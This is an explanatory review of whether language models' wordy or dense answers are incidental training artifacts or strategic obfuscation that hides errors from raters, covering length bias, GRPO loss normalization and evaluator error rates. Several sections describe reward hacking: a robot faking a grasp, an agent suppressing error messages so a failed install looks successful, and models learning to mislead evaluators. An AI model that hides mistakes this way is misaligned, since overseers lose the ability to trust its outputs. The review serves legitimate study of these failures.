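# Telling strategic obfuscation from incidental verbosity in language model outputs

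## What is being told apart, and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write answers that are longer or harder to follow than the question requires. Developers train these models partly on people's ratings, which could explain the habit in two ways. Raters may prefer long answers, in which case the extra words are a by-product. Or raters may score a confusing answer higher because they overlook its mistakes. A penalty on length would address the first problem but might do nothing about the second, since people can miss mistakes in short answers too.

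Take a small sum. A shirt costs $40, the shop takes 20 percent off, and the state adds 10 percent sales tax to the reduced price. The right answer is $35.20, because the discount brings the price to $32 and the tax on $32 is $3.20. Here is one wrong answer, written three ways:

- Short and plain: "Twenty percent off and ten percent tax make ten percent off. The shirt costs $36."
- Long and plain: "Good question! Let's work out what the shirt costs. The shirt starts at $40. The shop takes twenty percent off. Then there is a tax of ten percent. Twenty percent off and ten percent tax make ten percent off. So the shirt costs $36. I hope that helps!"
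- Short and dense: "Netting the ad valorem levy against the markdown leaves a 10% abatement on list: $36."

All three make the same mistake of offsetting one percentage against the other as though both applied to the same price. The long version shows verbosity, meaning words or tokens beyond what the content of an answer needs. It takes 48 words to say what the plain version says in 15. The dense version also has 15 words, but it shows complexity, meaning structure or language that makes an answer harder to follow, whatever its length.

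Checkability, which some papers call legibility, is how reliably a given evaluator, with given time and tools, can tell whether an answer is correct. It depends on both the answer and the evaluator. A shopper in a hurry would probably catch the mistake in the plain version and miss it in the dense one, while a tax accountant would catch it in either. Extra length can make an answer easier to check. A version that wrote out "the discount is 20 percent of $40, or $8; the tax is 10 percent of $40, or $4; the price is $36" would be longer than the dense one, but it would clearly show that the tax was mistakenly calculated on the price before the discount.

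### How ratings train a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call this last step policy optimization, where the "policy" is the language model being adjusted.

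In the most common design, the reward model gives each answer a single score, r, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Because the score covers the whole answer, it doesn't distinguish a sound argument from a confident tone or three extra paragraphs, so whatever tends to accompany a high score becomes more common. Lambert calls the reward at best a proxy for what developers want, and lists length bias, a preference for longer answers that quality does not justify, among RLHF's known problems. He also points out that RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Developers also train models on tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics, where an automatic check replaces the rater. A current model's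 long answers could therefore come from either kind of training.

Three quantities are easy to run together here. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment on whether such training makes evaluators easier to fool, keep them apart:

- True correctness is what developers really want. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale.
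- The human rating is what an individual person decides, usually in a hurry.
- The training reward is the cheap automatic stand-in for the human rating, most often a reward model's score.

For the shirt, true correctness is zero in every version. A human rater might reject the two plain versions and approve the dense one. The training reward is the score that a reward model trained on many such ratings would assign.

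Raters can misjudge answers, and the reward model can mispredict raters. If an answer exploits only the reward model, a person who reads it will see that it is bad. Wen and colleagues put in this category a model that Singhal and colleagues trained in 2023 on upvotes from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. It produced long answers of lower quality, which nobody had intended, but Wen and colleagues classify them as not misleading anyone. An answer that exploits the rater's own weaknesses is harder to deal with, because it works on the person who would have to notice the problem.

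### Three names for the cause

The dispute is over why an answer is verbose or complex, so it helps to have separate terms for different causes. Incidental verbosity is verbosity whose cause has nothing to do with whether evaluators find errors. Strategic obfuscation is complexity present because it lowers the evaluator's chance of finding errors, whether or not the model represents that purpose. Deliberate obfuscation is the narrower case of strategic obfuscation in which the model also internally represents its answer as wrong or doubtful and uses complexity to hide this.

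Training can produce strategic obfuscation without the model planning it. Suppose raters approve 30 of every 100 wrong answers in plain prose and 50 of every 100 in dense prose. Dense wrong answers then earn more reward on average than plain ones, so policy optimization makes dense prose more likely, unless it loses as much reward on right answers. The model never needs information about which of its answers are wrong or what raters tend to miss. The density still meets the definition of strategic obfuscation, which requires only that it be there because raters missed errors. Showing that the obfuscation is deliberate would also require evidence about what the model represents internally when it writes.

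OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early and rather clean case. People watched pairs of short video clips of a robot and picked the one closer to the goal, and a model of their judgments supplied the reward. The robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. One can explain this without assuming that the robot had any notion of a camera or a viewer, because evaluators approved of clips with the hand in that position and training reinforced whatever they approved of. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

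Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour in their experiment "unintended", meaning that the developers did not aim for it. The term does not specify what the model represents.

### What the measures catch and miss

Length is the easiest property to measure, and researchers usually measure it in tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Models split text differently, so their token counts are not strictly comparable, and a raw count does not separate necessary words from padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. For each of 304 prompts, Borisov and colleagues wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, such as "Paris" or a single line of code. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters by which its reply exceeds that baseline, or zero if the reply is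 shorter. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by an order of magnitude. The method requires people to agree on the minimal answer, and prompts on which people disagreed were revised or removed. This limits the method to simple requests, whereas hidden errors matter most in long arguments and programs.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. The definition is general in principle, but to apply it they chose questions whose correct answers are one to three tokens long, told the models to be as concise as possible, and counted every response of more than three tokens as verbose. They sorted these responses by hand into five types: repeating the question, listing several candidate answers, ambiguity, needless detail and needless formatting. Some of these types involve more than extra length. One model,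 asked for the size of a dataset with 3,029 items, replied "It is very large", and the problem with that reply is surely that it omits the number, not that it is too long. A list of candidates is longer than a single answer, but it may also be harder to mark wrong. So even a careful count of excess words is not enough to tell whether the excess is incidental.

For the difficulty of prose, the best-known measure is the Gunning Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised in 1952 as an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs to follow a text on first reading:

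Fog = 0.4 × (average sentence length in words + percentage of complex words)

A complex word has three or more syllables, excluding proper nouns, familiar jargon, compounds and common endings such as -ing. The index is meant for passages of about 100 words, but the shirt answers show how it behaves. The short plain version averages 7.5 words per sentence and has no complex words, so it scores 3.0. The long plain version scores 2.4 because its padding comes in short sentences. The dense version is one sentence of 15 words, two of them complex ("valorem" and "abatement"), and scores 11.3. The index usefully separates density from length, but it misses much else. It counts "interesting" as complex but not "levy", and shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

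It is doubtful that such formulas track reading effort well. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading paragraphs from newspaper articles, each either in its original form or in a version simplified by language teachers. They then tested whether the difference in score between the two versions predicted the difference in reading ease. For 20 scoring methods, including the Fog index and ratings by recent language models, the correlations tended to be low and often not statistically significant. Simple word properties did better, especially surprisal, which measures how unpredictable a word is in its context. The formulas also did better when comparing texts on different topics, which suggests that their scores reflect subject matter as well as style.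 A Fog score is therefore most informative when comparing answers to the same question, though even then it doesn't measure how easily a reader can find an error.

Researchers measure code by its structure. One measure is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program. A program with no branches scores 1, and in simple cases each "if" or loop adds 1. Another measure is the number of helper functions, named sub-programs that each do part of the work. Wen and colleagues print two wrong solutions to the same problem. The first isolates its test in a helper function, where evaluators easily located the error. The second has no helper functions, only nested loops and conditions, and evaluators resorted to trying test inputs, all of which the program passed. But cyclomatic complexity is an imperfect sign of obfuscation, because some problems need many branches in any solution,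 the score tends to rise with program size, and a single opaque line of arithmetic scores only 1.

Measuring checkability directly requires human evaluators working under a time limit. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program, which they could run. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, allowed 45 seconds for a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and they note that accuracy under a time limit is only one of many ways to measure legibility. Their formal definition requires both completeness, meaning that the model writes correct solutions and the checker accepts them, and soundness, meaning that the checker rejects every incorrect solution, including those produced by a similar model to fool it.

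Accuracy combines how well evaluators judge right answers with how well they judge wrong ones. If 60 answers in 100 are right, an evaluator who approves everything is 60 percent accurate but has found no errors. The error-detection rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators mark as wrong, avoids this problem. So does its complement, the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. When Wen and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, they computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions got wrong, so that a change in which questions the model failed would not be mistaken for a change in the evaluators' judgment. Both rates depend on who the evaluators are and how much time they have. A fall in error detection also has several possible causes. For example, the errors may have become subtler while the prose stayed as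 clear as before.

### What counts as a signature

A signature is a measurable pattern that one explanation predicts and its rivals do not. Its strength as evidence depends on the ratio of the pattern's probability under one explanation to its probability under the rival. If a pattern has a 90 percent chance of appearing under strategic obfuscation and an 80 percent chance under incidental verbosity, observing it multiplies the odds of obfuscation by only 1.125. With chances of 80 and 10 percent, it multiplies the odds by eight.

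By this standard, the finding that answers get longer with training is nearly useless, because every proposed explanation predicts it. Showing that answers become harder to check is not enough either. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model with an automatic grader that scored only whether the final answer was right, so there was no evaluator to fool. The solutions still grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. People judging them became slower and less accurate. Wen and colleagues predict that if RLHF teaches models to mislead, approval should rise out of proportion to correctness, and evaluators' error and false positive rates should increase. These are reasonable tests for misleading answers in general, but false arguments that were smoother and more consistent would produce the same results without being more complex.

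A sharper measure compares how much wrong and right answers lengthen during training. Suppose a model's wrong answers average 120 words before training and 200 after, while its right answers average 100 before and 150 after. The gap between them grows from 20 words to 50. The difference-in-differences, which is the gap after training minus the gap before, is therefore 30 words. It would be zero if training lengthened all answers by the same number of words.

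There are three competing explanations for why language models give wordy or complex answers. The first is that wordiness is a side effect of training, because raters or reward models favour length for reasons unrelated to errors. The second is that training selects answers that are hard to check, because evaluators miss more of the mistakes in them. The third is that complex answers carry complex information, some of which would be lost if they were simplified.

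Four questions divide these views:

1. Do wrong answers become longer and harder to read over training by more than right answers do?
2. Do length and complexity themselves make people miss errors?
3. Does the complexity of a model's answers change when the checker changes, for instance to one with more time or better tools?
4. Does a model have to know that its answer is wrong for the pattern to appear?

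## The view that wordiness is a side effect of training

Training can lengthen a model's answers even if graders catch every mistake. Reward models may score answers higher just for being longer, the formula that turns scores into updates may penalise long wrong answers too lightly, and the model may carry habits that help on hard questions over to easy ones. On this view, developers could remove the extra words by fixing a reward model or a few lines of code.

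### Reward models that favour length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from longer answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open-ended questions, and Stack uses upvotes to rank answers from StackExchange. RLCD is a set of dialogues built without human comparisons. A model wrote both replies, and the worse one came from a prompt with an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". Singhal and colleagues then optimized the models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm, using a penalty to keep each model close to its starting point. Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

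Singhal and colleagues tested whether reward rose because answers improved or only because they got longer. They sorted the answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. Better arguments should raise the reward at every length, whereas writing more would leave the reward within each group unchanged. Gains within groups made up 2 percent of the total rise in reward on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it. However, when a stronger penalty on departing from the starting model kept the lengths closer together, the share was still only 15 percent.

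They then replaced the reward model with a score based only on length, which was highest at a target number of tokens. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's in 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. Ordinary PPO with a learned reward model achieved 58, 58 and 63 percent. The length score contains no information about which mistakes people overlook, yet training on it reproduced nearly all of the improvement.

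The simulated judges may favor longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers and kept the longest, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent of comparisons. The answers from length-only training were shorter, at 118 tokens, but won more often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty on departing from the starting model discourages repetition, so the model has to add description to make its answers longer.

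Changes to the PPO step helped only partly. Singhal and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, a direct penalty on length, rescaled rewards, and updates that left out long answers. These usually made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but never as short as the starting model's, and some runs failed to train. Changing the preference data had larger but uneven effects. On Stack, balancing the data so that longer answers didn't win more often than shorter ones reduced the average answer to 148 tokens, and the simulated judges preferred these answers over those from ordinary PPO 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, the same step left the reward model barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

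The original preferences favored longer answers only slightly. The longer answer won 55.7 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59.6 percent on Stack and 63.1 percent on RLCD. In the usual reward formula, a 55.7 percent chance of winning corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.23 points. However, the reward models learned little from most pairs, and their confident predictions, including the confidently wrong ones, mostly followed length. Policy optimization reinforces whatever raises the score, so a small reward advantage for length can have a large effect when the reward model has learned to reward little else.

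Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, found the same strong link between length and reward in 4,000 answers, using a reward model trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a weaker but persistent link in recent reward models, with rank correlations of roughly 0.27 to 0.37, even for some whose developers had trained them to have no length bias. Such a correlation doesn't prove bias, because some questions need a long answer. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a 2025 experiment by Bu and colleagues found that balancing the data by length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which annotators wanted the longer answer.

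Singhal and colleagues identified learned reward models as the main source of wordiness, but *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a later experiment (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) in which answers grew longer without such a model. The experiment instead used a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer, to score answers. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and longer answers tended to satisfy more of them.

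### How the loss function lengthens wrong answers

The language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote increasingly long answers throughout its training on automatically checked problems, even without a reward model that could have favoured length. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the growth to the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

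GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of G answers, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of four are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely. Leaving out a cap on the size of each change, the quantity it maximizes is

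J = (1/G) × Σ over answers [ (A / L) × Σ over tokens ρ ]

Here L is the answer's length in tokens, and ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. At the start of an update ρ equals 1, so each token has a weight of A/L, apart from the factor 1/G that all answers share.

The bias comes from dividing by L, the answer's length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.0025 per token if it is 400 tokens long, so training discourages the longer wrong answer less. Among right answers, training favours brevity, because each token of a 100-token answer gets four times as much reinforcement as each token of a 400-token answer.

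Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this reasoning considers the division by L but not the sum over tokens. A longer answer has a smaller penalty per token but more tokens, so 400 penalties of 0.0025 come to the same total as 100 penalties of 0.01. This is true, but it doesn't remove the bias. The standard method for maximizing expected reward multiplies the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities by A, however long the answer is. GRPO multiplies it by A/L, so the pressure against the 400-token wrong answer is a quarter as strong as the pressure against the 100-token one.

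Fatemi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about GRPO through a different argument. Every answer ends with a token that marks its end. When the advantage is negative, training makes this token less likely too, so the model tends to keep writing.

Their main argument concerns PPO. PPO uses a second network to estimate, at each token, the reward still to come, and assigns credit according to how far events depart from the estimates. The reward arrives only at the last token. If the estimates barely change along the way, the only large surprise is the final one, R, which is the reward minus the last estimate. The last token then has an advantage of R, the one before it λR, the one before that λ²R, and so on, where λ is a setting commonly equal to 0.95. In a long answer these add up to about R/(1 − λ). Averaging over the T tokens of the answer and reversing the sign gives the loss, the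 quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss ≈ −R / (T × (1 − λ))

For a wrong answer with R = −1, the loss is about 0.2 at 100 tokens and 0.05 at 400, so the longer answer has the lower loss. For a right answer with R = +1, the loss is −0.2 at 100 tokens and −0.05 at 400, so the shorter answer has the lower loss.

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt earned the same reward of −0.5, and the loss fell as the answers grew longer. They take this as direct evidence that minimizing the loss causes the growth, but it is weaker than that because the loss formula divides by answer length, so the loss would have fallen whatever had made the answers longer. The run does show that answers can lengthen even when longer ones never earn a higher reward.

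GRPO had the opposite effect on problems of this kind, shortening answers to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group is wrong, every advantage is zero, so only the penalty for departing from the starting model still affects training. GRPO's bias towards long wrong answers therefore arises only when a group also contains some right ones.

The PPO argument depends on averaging over the answer's length. PPO's formula does not include this step, but all five popular open-source implementations that Liu and colleagues examined divide by length. The researchers suspect that programmers carried the division over from the initial training on text, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. If they are right, much of the verbosity in reasoning models came from a coding convention.

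To correct this, Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They compared the two versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning competition mathematics. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising, but under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without hurting performance. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues tested the role of wrong answers more directly in *RL in Name Only?* (2025), using arithmetic puzzles. Answer length stayed roughly constant when they trained a model only on its correct answers, but grew when they included the wrong ones.

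How much this bias matters in practice is less settled. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes its effect in GRPO as minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. The remedies also have drawbacks. Dr. GRPO makes updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). Another common remedy averages over all the tokens in a group at once, but *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that the balance between right and wrong answers then depends on their average lengths.

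Training does not always make answers longer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median answer length fell while two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters trained on automatically checked answers. Fatemi and colleagues expect answers to get shorter when a model succeeds often enough. In their runs on competition problems that the model solved between 16 and 38 percent of the time, accuracy rose and answers became shorter. Further PPO training on eight problems cut a small model's average answer length across four benchmarks from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens, while average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 percent.

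### Longer answers to questions already solved

Advantages are also zero when every answer in a group is correct. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets and found that, for more than half the problems in each set, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. GRPO's reward does not directly push the model to change its answers to such problems.

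In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) picked out questions that a model already answered correctly every time and tracked the length of its answers as training continued. The answers grew longer, both under reinforcement learning and when the model learned by imitating example solutions. Answers to test questions outside the training data also grew longer, so the model had not merely memorized long answers to particular problems.

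Wu and colleagues attribute the wordiness to the model using the same parameters for every question. Stopping to doubt and check can help on a hard problem, and training makes the model more likely to write words such as "wait" and "however", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. The model then writes them on easy problems too. They found that these words became more frequent on both easy and hard questions, with a larger increase on the hard ones. This supports their explanation but doesn't establish it, since a longer answer can contain more of these words whatever made it longer.

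Wu and colleagues also showed that much of the extra text was unnecessary. During training they cut off unusually long answers, but only on questions where every answer in the group was right. In one run, the average length on a mathematics competition fell from 15,498 to 3,342 tokens, while accuracy rose from 30.0 to 43.1 percent. The trimming was not solely responsible, because the run also included further reinforcement learning and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per training answer. Hiding mistakes from a person is a poor explanation for the growth in length, because a program did all the checking and they first noticed the growth on questions the model was already getting right.

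### What the view predicts

The causes of incidental verbosity predict different patterns in right and wrong answers.

| Cause | Do wrong answers lengthen more than right ones? | What should reduce the extra length |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model favours length | Not unless they gain more reward from it | Less biased preference data or a better reward model |
| The loss divides by answer length | Yes | Removing the division |
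| Habits spread from hard questions | Perhaps overall, because hard questions produce more errors; less so on any one question | Trimming answers to questions the model already solves |

The second row matters most for the dispute because it shows how training can lengthen wrong answers in particular, even when no human rater is involved. Suppose researchers find that training has widened the length gap between wrong and right answers by 30 words. The cause could be strategic obfuscation, a loss function that divides by length, or a tendency of the model to write more when it is unsure. The result is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which algorithm they used. Ideally, they would repeat the training without the division and see whether the gap still widens.

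Changing the checker is a better way to test these explanations. If answers get longer because raters miss errors, a checker that catches more errors should make them shorter or plainer. If the loss function is the cause, a better checker might make answers longer at first, because more of them would fail and receive a negative advantage. If the cause is a reward model that favors length, more skilled evaluators should make no difference until someone retrains it on new ratings. None of these explanations requires the model to represent its answer as wrong.

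This view explains complexity less well than wordiness. Neither a reward for length nor a loss that divides by length gives a model a reason to write the short, dense answer about the shirt. The evidence on GRPO and on solved questions also mostly concerns the long reasoning that models produce before a final answer, so it bears less directly on the shorter explanations that people read and rate.

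### Whether raters like length because it is hard to check

The argument from reward models is weak in that it takes the raters' preference for length as given. Suppose a rater compares two answers that contain the same mistake. She spots it in the short answer but misses it in the fourth paragraph of the long one, so she prefers the long one. The reward model learns only that the longer answer won. After thousands of such comparisons it has what looks like an ordinary length bias, but the extra length is no longer incidental, because the bias began with errors that raters missed. Shen and colleagues remark that annotators can be expected to favour longer text, which leaves open why they do.

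Defenders of the view can reply that the preference for length also appears where nobody was checking for errors. RLCD, which had no human raters, showed the strongest preference for length of Singhal and colleagues' three datasets. Rubrics that give credit for including things also favour longer answers. Reward models also pick up preferences that could hardly conceal a mistake. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a bias towards exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among their known biases. Some people also prefer a longer answer because they asked for detail.

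This reply shows that length bias can arise without missed errors, but missed errors may still have contributed in WebGPT, where people judged the answers and their preference for longer ones was small enough that oversights could explain all of it. To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which answers contained mistakes and vary the time raters had to find them. If raters favoured length just as strongly when both answers were correct, and extra time made no difference, the preference would be incidental. If the preference appeared mainly when the longer answer contained a mistake, and weakened as raters had more time to check, the reward model would have learned its length bias from errors that people missed.

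## The view that training selects answers that are hard to check

The second explanation for wordy and complex answers generalises from the rater who prefers a long answer because she misses its mistake. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Evaluators miss some of the errors in the answers they judge.
2. They miss more errors when an answer is complex.
3. Training makes a kind of answer more common the more often evaluators approve of it.
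4. Training therefore favours complexity where it hides errors.

The premises are plausible, but they omit that complexity can also lead evaluators to reject correct answers. Training selects for complexity overall only if complexity gains more approval for wrong answers than it loses for correct ones.

### How often evaluators miss errors

Experts miss errors even in their own field. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), a summary for clinicians, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors adequately, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians still considered the drafts safe.

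People can miss errors even when warned to expect them. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an automatic judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. They altered some of its scores by at least two points, then showed altered and correct scores to 12 people with teaching experience. They told these teachers that the judge could be wrong and asked how far they agreed with each score. In a pair made up of one of the 26 altered scores and one of the 80 correct ones, the teachers' ratings would identify the altered score about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

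Developers often use a language model to supply the training reward, so automated evaluators matter as well. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing scientific manuscripts found 12.1 percent of 145 verified errors. A prompt telling them to verify the content raised this to 22.2 percent. Both models were already dated by then, and newer ones probably do better.

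The first premise is therefore safe, but it would support selection for anything that makes errors less visible. Leaving out an awkward fact can do this without making the answer complex. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking clinical notes are especially likely to miss omissions. Physicians, by contrast, caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. If these results hold more widely, training against an automated judge could favour answers that leave things out over dense ones.

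This view depends on its second premise, that complexity itself causes evaluators' mistakes. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, but formal prose can impress evaluators without confusing them. Showing that complexity causes the mistakes requires an experiment that changes only the presentation and keeps the content fixed.

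### What training rewards when the rater sees only part

The third premise is close to a definition of RLHF. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out its consequences when a rater sees only part of what a system did. In the paper's model, the rater forms a belief about the rest and rates the behaviour by its expected value. With unlimited ratings, RLHF then favours the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best one.

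Call a policy's true average value J and its average value in the rater's eyes J_obs. The difference comes from two kinds of error. E⁺ is the average amount by which she overrates the behaviour, and E⁻ is the average amount by which she underrates it:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose the best policy is worth 10 but looks worth 8, while the policy that RLHF selects is worth 7 but looks worth 9. The difference between apparent and true value, J_obs − J, rises from −2 to +2. That rise requires more overrating, less underrating, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the system gives up real value to make a better impression. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal and would not select the optimal policy.

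In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the rater isn't suspicious enough when the log doesn't mention a package, hiding a failed installation gets a higher reward than leaving the error visible, so RLHF trains the agent to hide it.

In the overjustification example, RLHF makes the agent verbose. The default log reports only errors, so it doesn't record a successful installation, and a very suspicious rater assumes that the agent skipped the job. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that it did the work but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. RLHF trains it to do so anyway. This verbosity results from the rater's limited view, but it isn't strategic obfuscation, because the long log makes the truth easier to establish. When Lang and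 colleagues trained simple agents on simulated ratings, the agents changed their behaviour at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

This result doesn't apply directly to complex prose. A rater cannot see the suppressed error message, but one with enough time and skill could find a mistake in a dense paragraph. One can treat whatever the rater fails to take in as unseen, but the proof that RLHF maximises J_obs assumes that the same behaviour always produces the same observation, and a rater may catch a mistake one day and miss it another. The result is better read as support for the third premise than as a proof about complex answers.

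### Why complexity should fail against a sceptical reader

A suspicious rater would have defeated the agent that hid its errors. Economists developed an older version of this point, known as unravelling, around 1980 to explain why sellers disclose the quality of their goods.

Suppose each seller has a product worth a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. A seller can state the value plainly or hide it in a report that nobody can decipher. If all sellers hide it, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so every seller with a 6 or more gains by stating the value. Once they do, buyers infer that an indecipherable report means a value between 1 and 5, or 3 on average, so sellers with a 4 or 5 state theirs too. The average behind the remaining reports is now 2, so sellers with a 3 state theirs, followed by those with a 2. Only sellers with a 1 still use indecipherable reports, and buyers correctly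 infer what their products are worth.

If raters reasoned like this, they would take needless complexity as a bad sign and training would remove it. But the reasoning only works if buyers know that the seller could have spoken plainly, and a rater looking at a dense proof often can't tell whether the problem required a dense one.

### An experiment with senders who could not lie

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested the prediction in a setting where no report needed to be complex. They recruited 294 people to play 30 rounds of a game. In each round the computer paired the players at random, made one the sender and the other the receiver, and drew a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender saw the number and chose how many numbers the report would contain, from 1 to 20. The computer then filled the report with whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret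 number, so a 7 could appear as "7" or as a table of 20 numbers.

The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, and senders earned more for higher ones. Senders could make the number tedious to work out, but they could not misstate it. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the length of the report and the guess.

Under unravelling, senders would use one-number reports for every secret number above 1. Instead, they used reports of more than five numbers over half the time, mostly to hide low secret numbers. Most senders with a secret number of 1 or 2 chose the full 20 numbers, while most with a 9 or 10 chose a single number. For secret numbers in the middle, senders used reports of at least 15 numbers about a third of the time.

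Complex reports benefited senders because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low, by an average of 1.18 when it was 1 and 0.94 when it was 2. Guesses were off by an average of 0.24 when the report was a single number and 1.28 when it contained 20 numbers. Excluding receivers who ran out of time reduces the 1.28 to 1.01. These results support the second premise, at least for sums.

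Jin and colleagues considered two reasons why receivers did not mark down complex reports enough. Some receivers were naive about what complexity meant. When asked afterwards for the average secret number behind reports of 16 to 20 numbers, 12.6 percent of the players gave too high a figure. Others were overconfident about their adding. Of the 160 players who took a test of four such sums, 33.8 percent overestimated how many they had answered correctly. Senders seldom hid a 7 in a long report, so a receiver who hurriedly adds one up to 7 should doubt the result, but an overconfident receiver trusts it.

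Overconfidence would explain why players guessed too high when they received the longest reports, even though they knew that complexity is a bad sign. Their guesses while playing averaged 4.2, above the true average of 3.6, but they later estimated the average for such reports at 2.5.

To compare the explanations, Jin and colleagues simulated receivers who understood the senders' behaviour correctly but made ordinary arithmetic mistakes and occasionally guessed at random. On long reports hiding low numbers, the simulated receivers guessed 0.71 too high, and the real ones 0.77. These errors can therefore explain most of the gain from hiding a low number without naivety or overconfidence, because a receiver who misreads a 1 can only guess too high. The two biases matter more for middle numbers, where the simulated receivers guessed 0.18 too low and the real ones 0.10 too high. When overconfidence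 was added to the simulation, the receivers guessed 0.02 too high, whereas adding only naivety left their guesses 0.15 too low.

Practice didn't restore unravelling. Receivers made smaller mistakes as the 30 rounds went on, but senders learned to use more complexity for low numbers. In a similar game in which senders could withhold the number, repeated feedback had brought players close to the theoretical prediction.

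Raters who judge a model's answers are in some ways in a worse position than these receivers, because they seldom learn afterwards which answers were wrong. But the comparison is limited, because adding up 20 numbers is unlike following an argument. The senders also knew their secret number and chose a report to suit it, and RLHF does not require a model to do anything like this.

### A small model of approval

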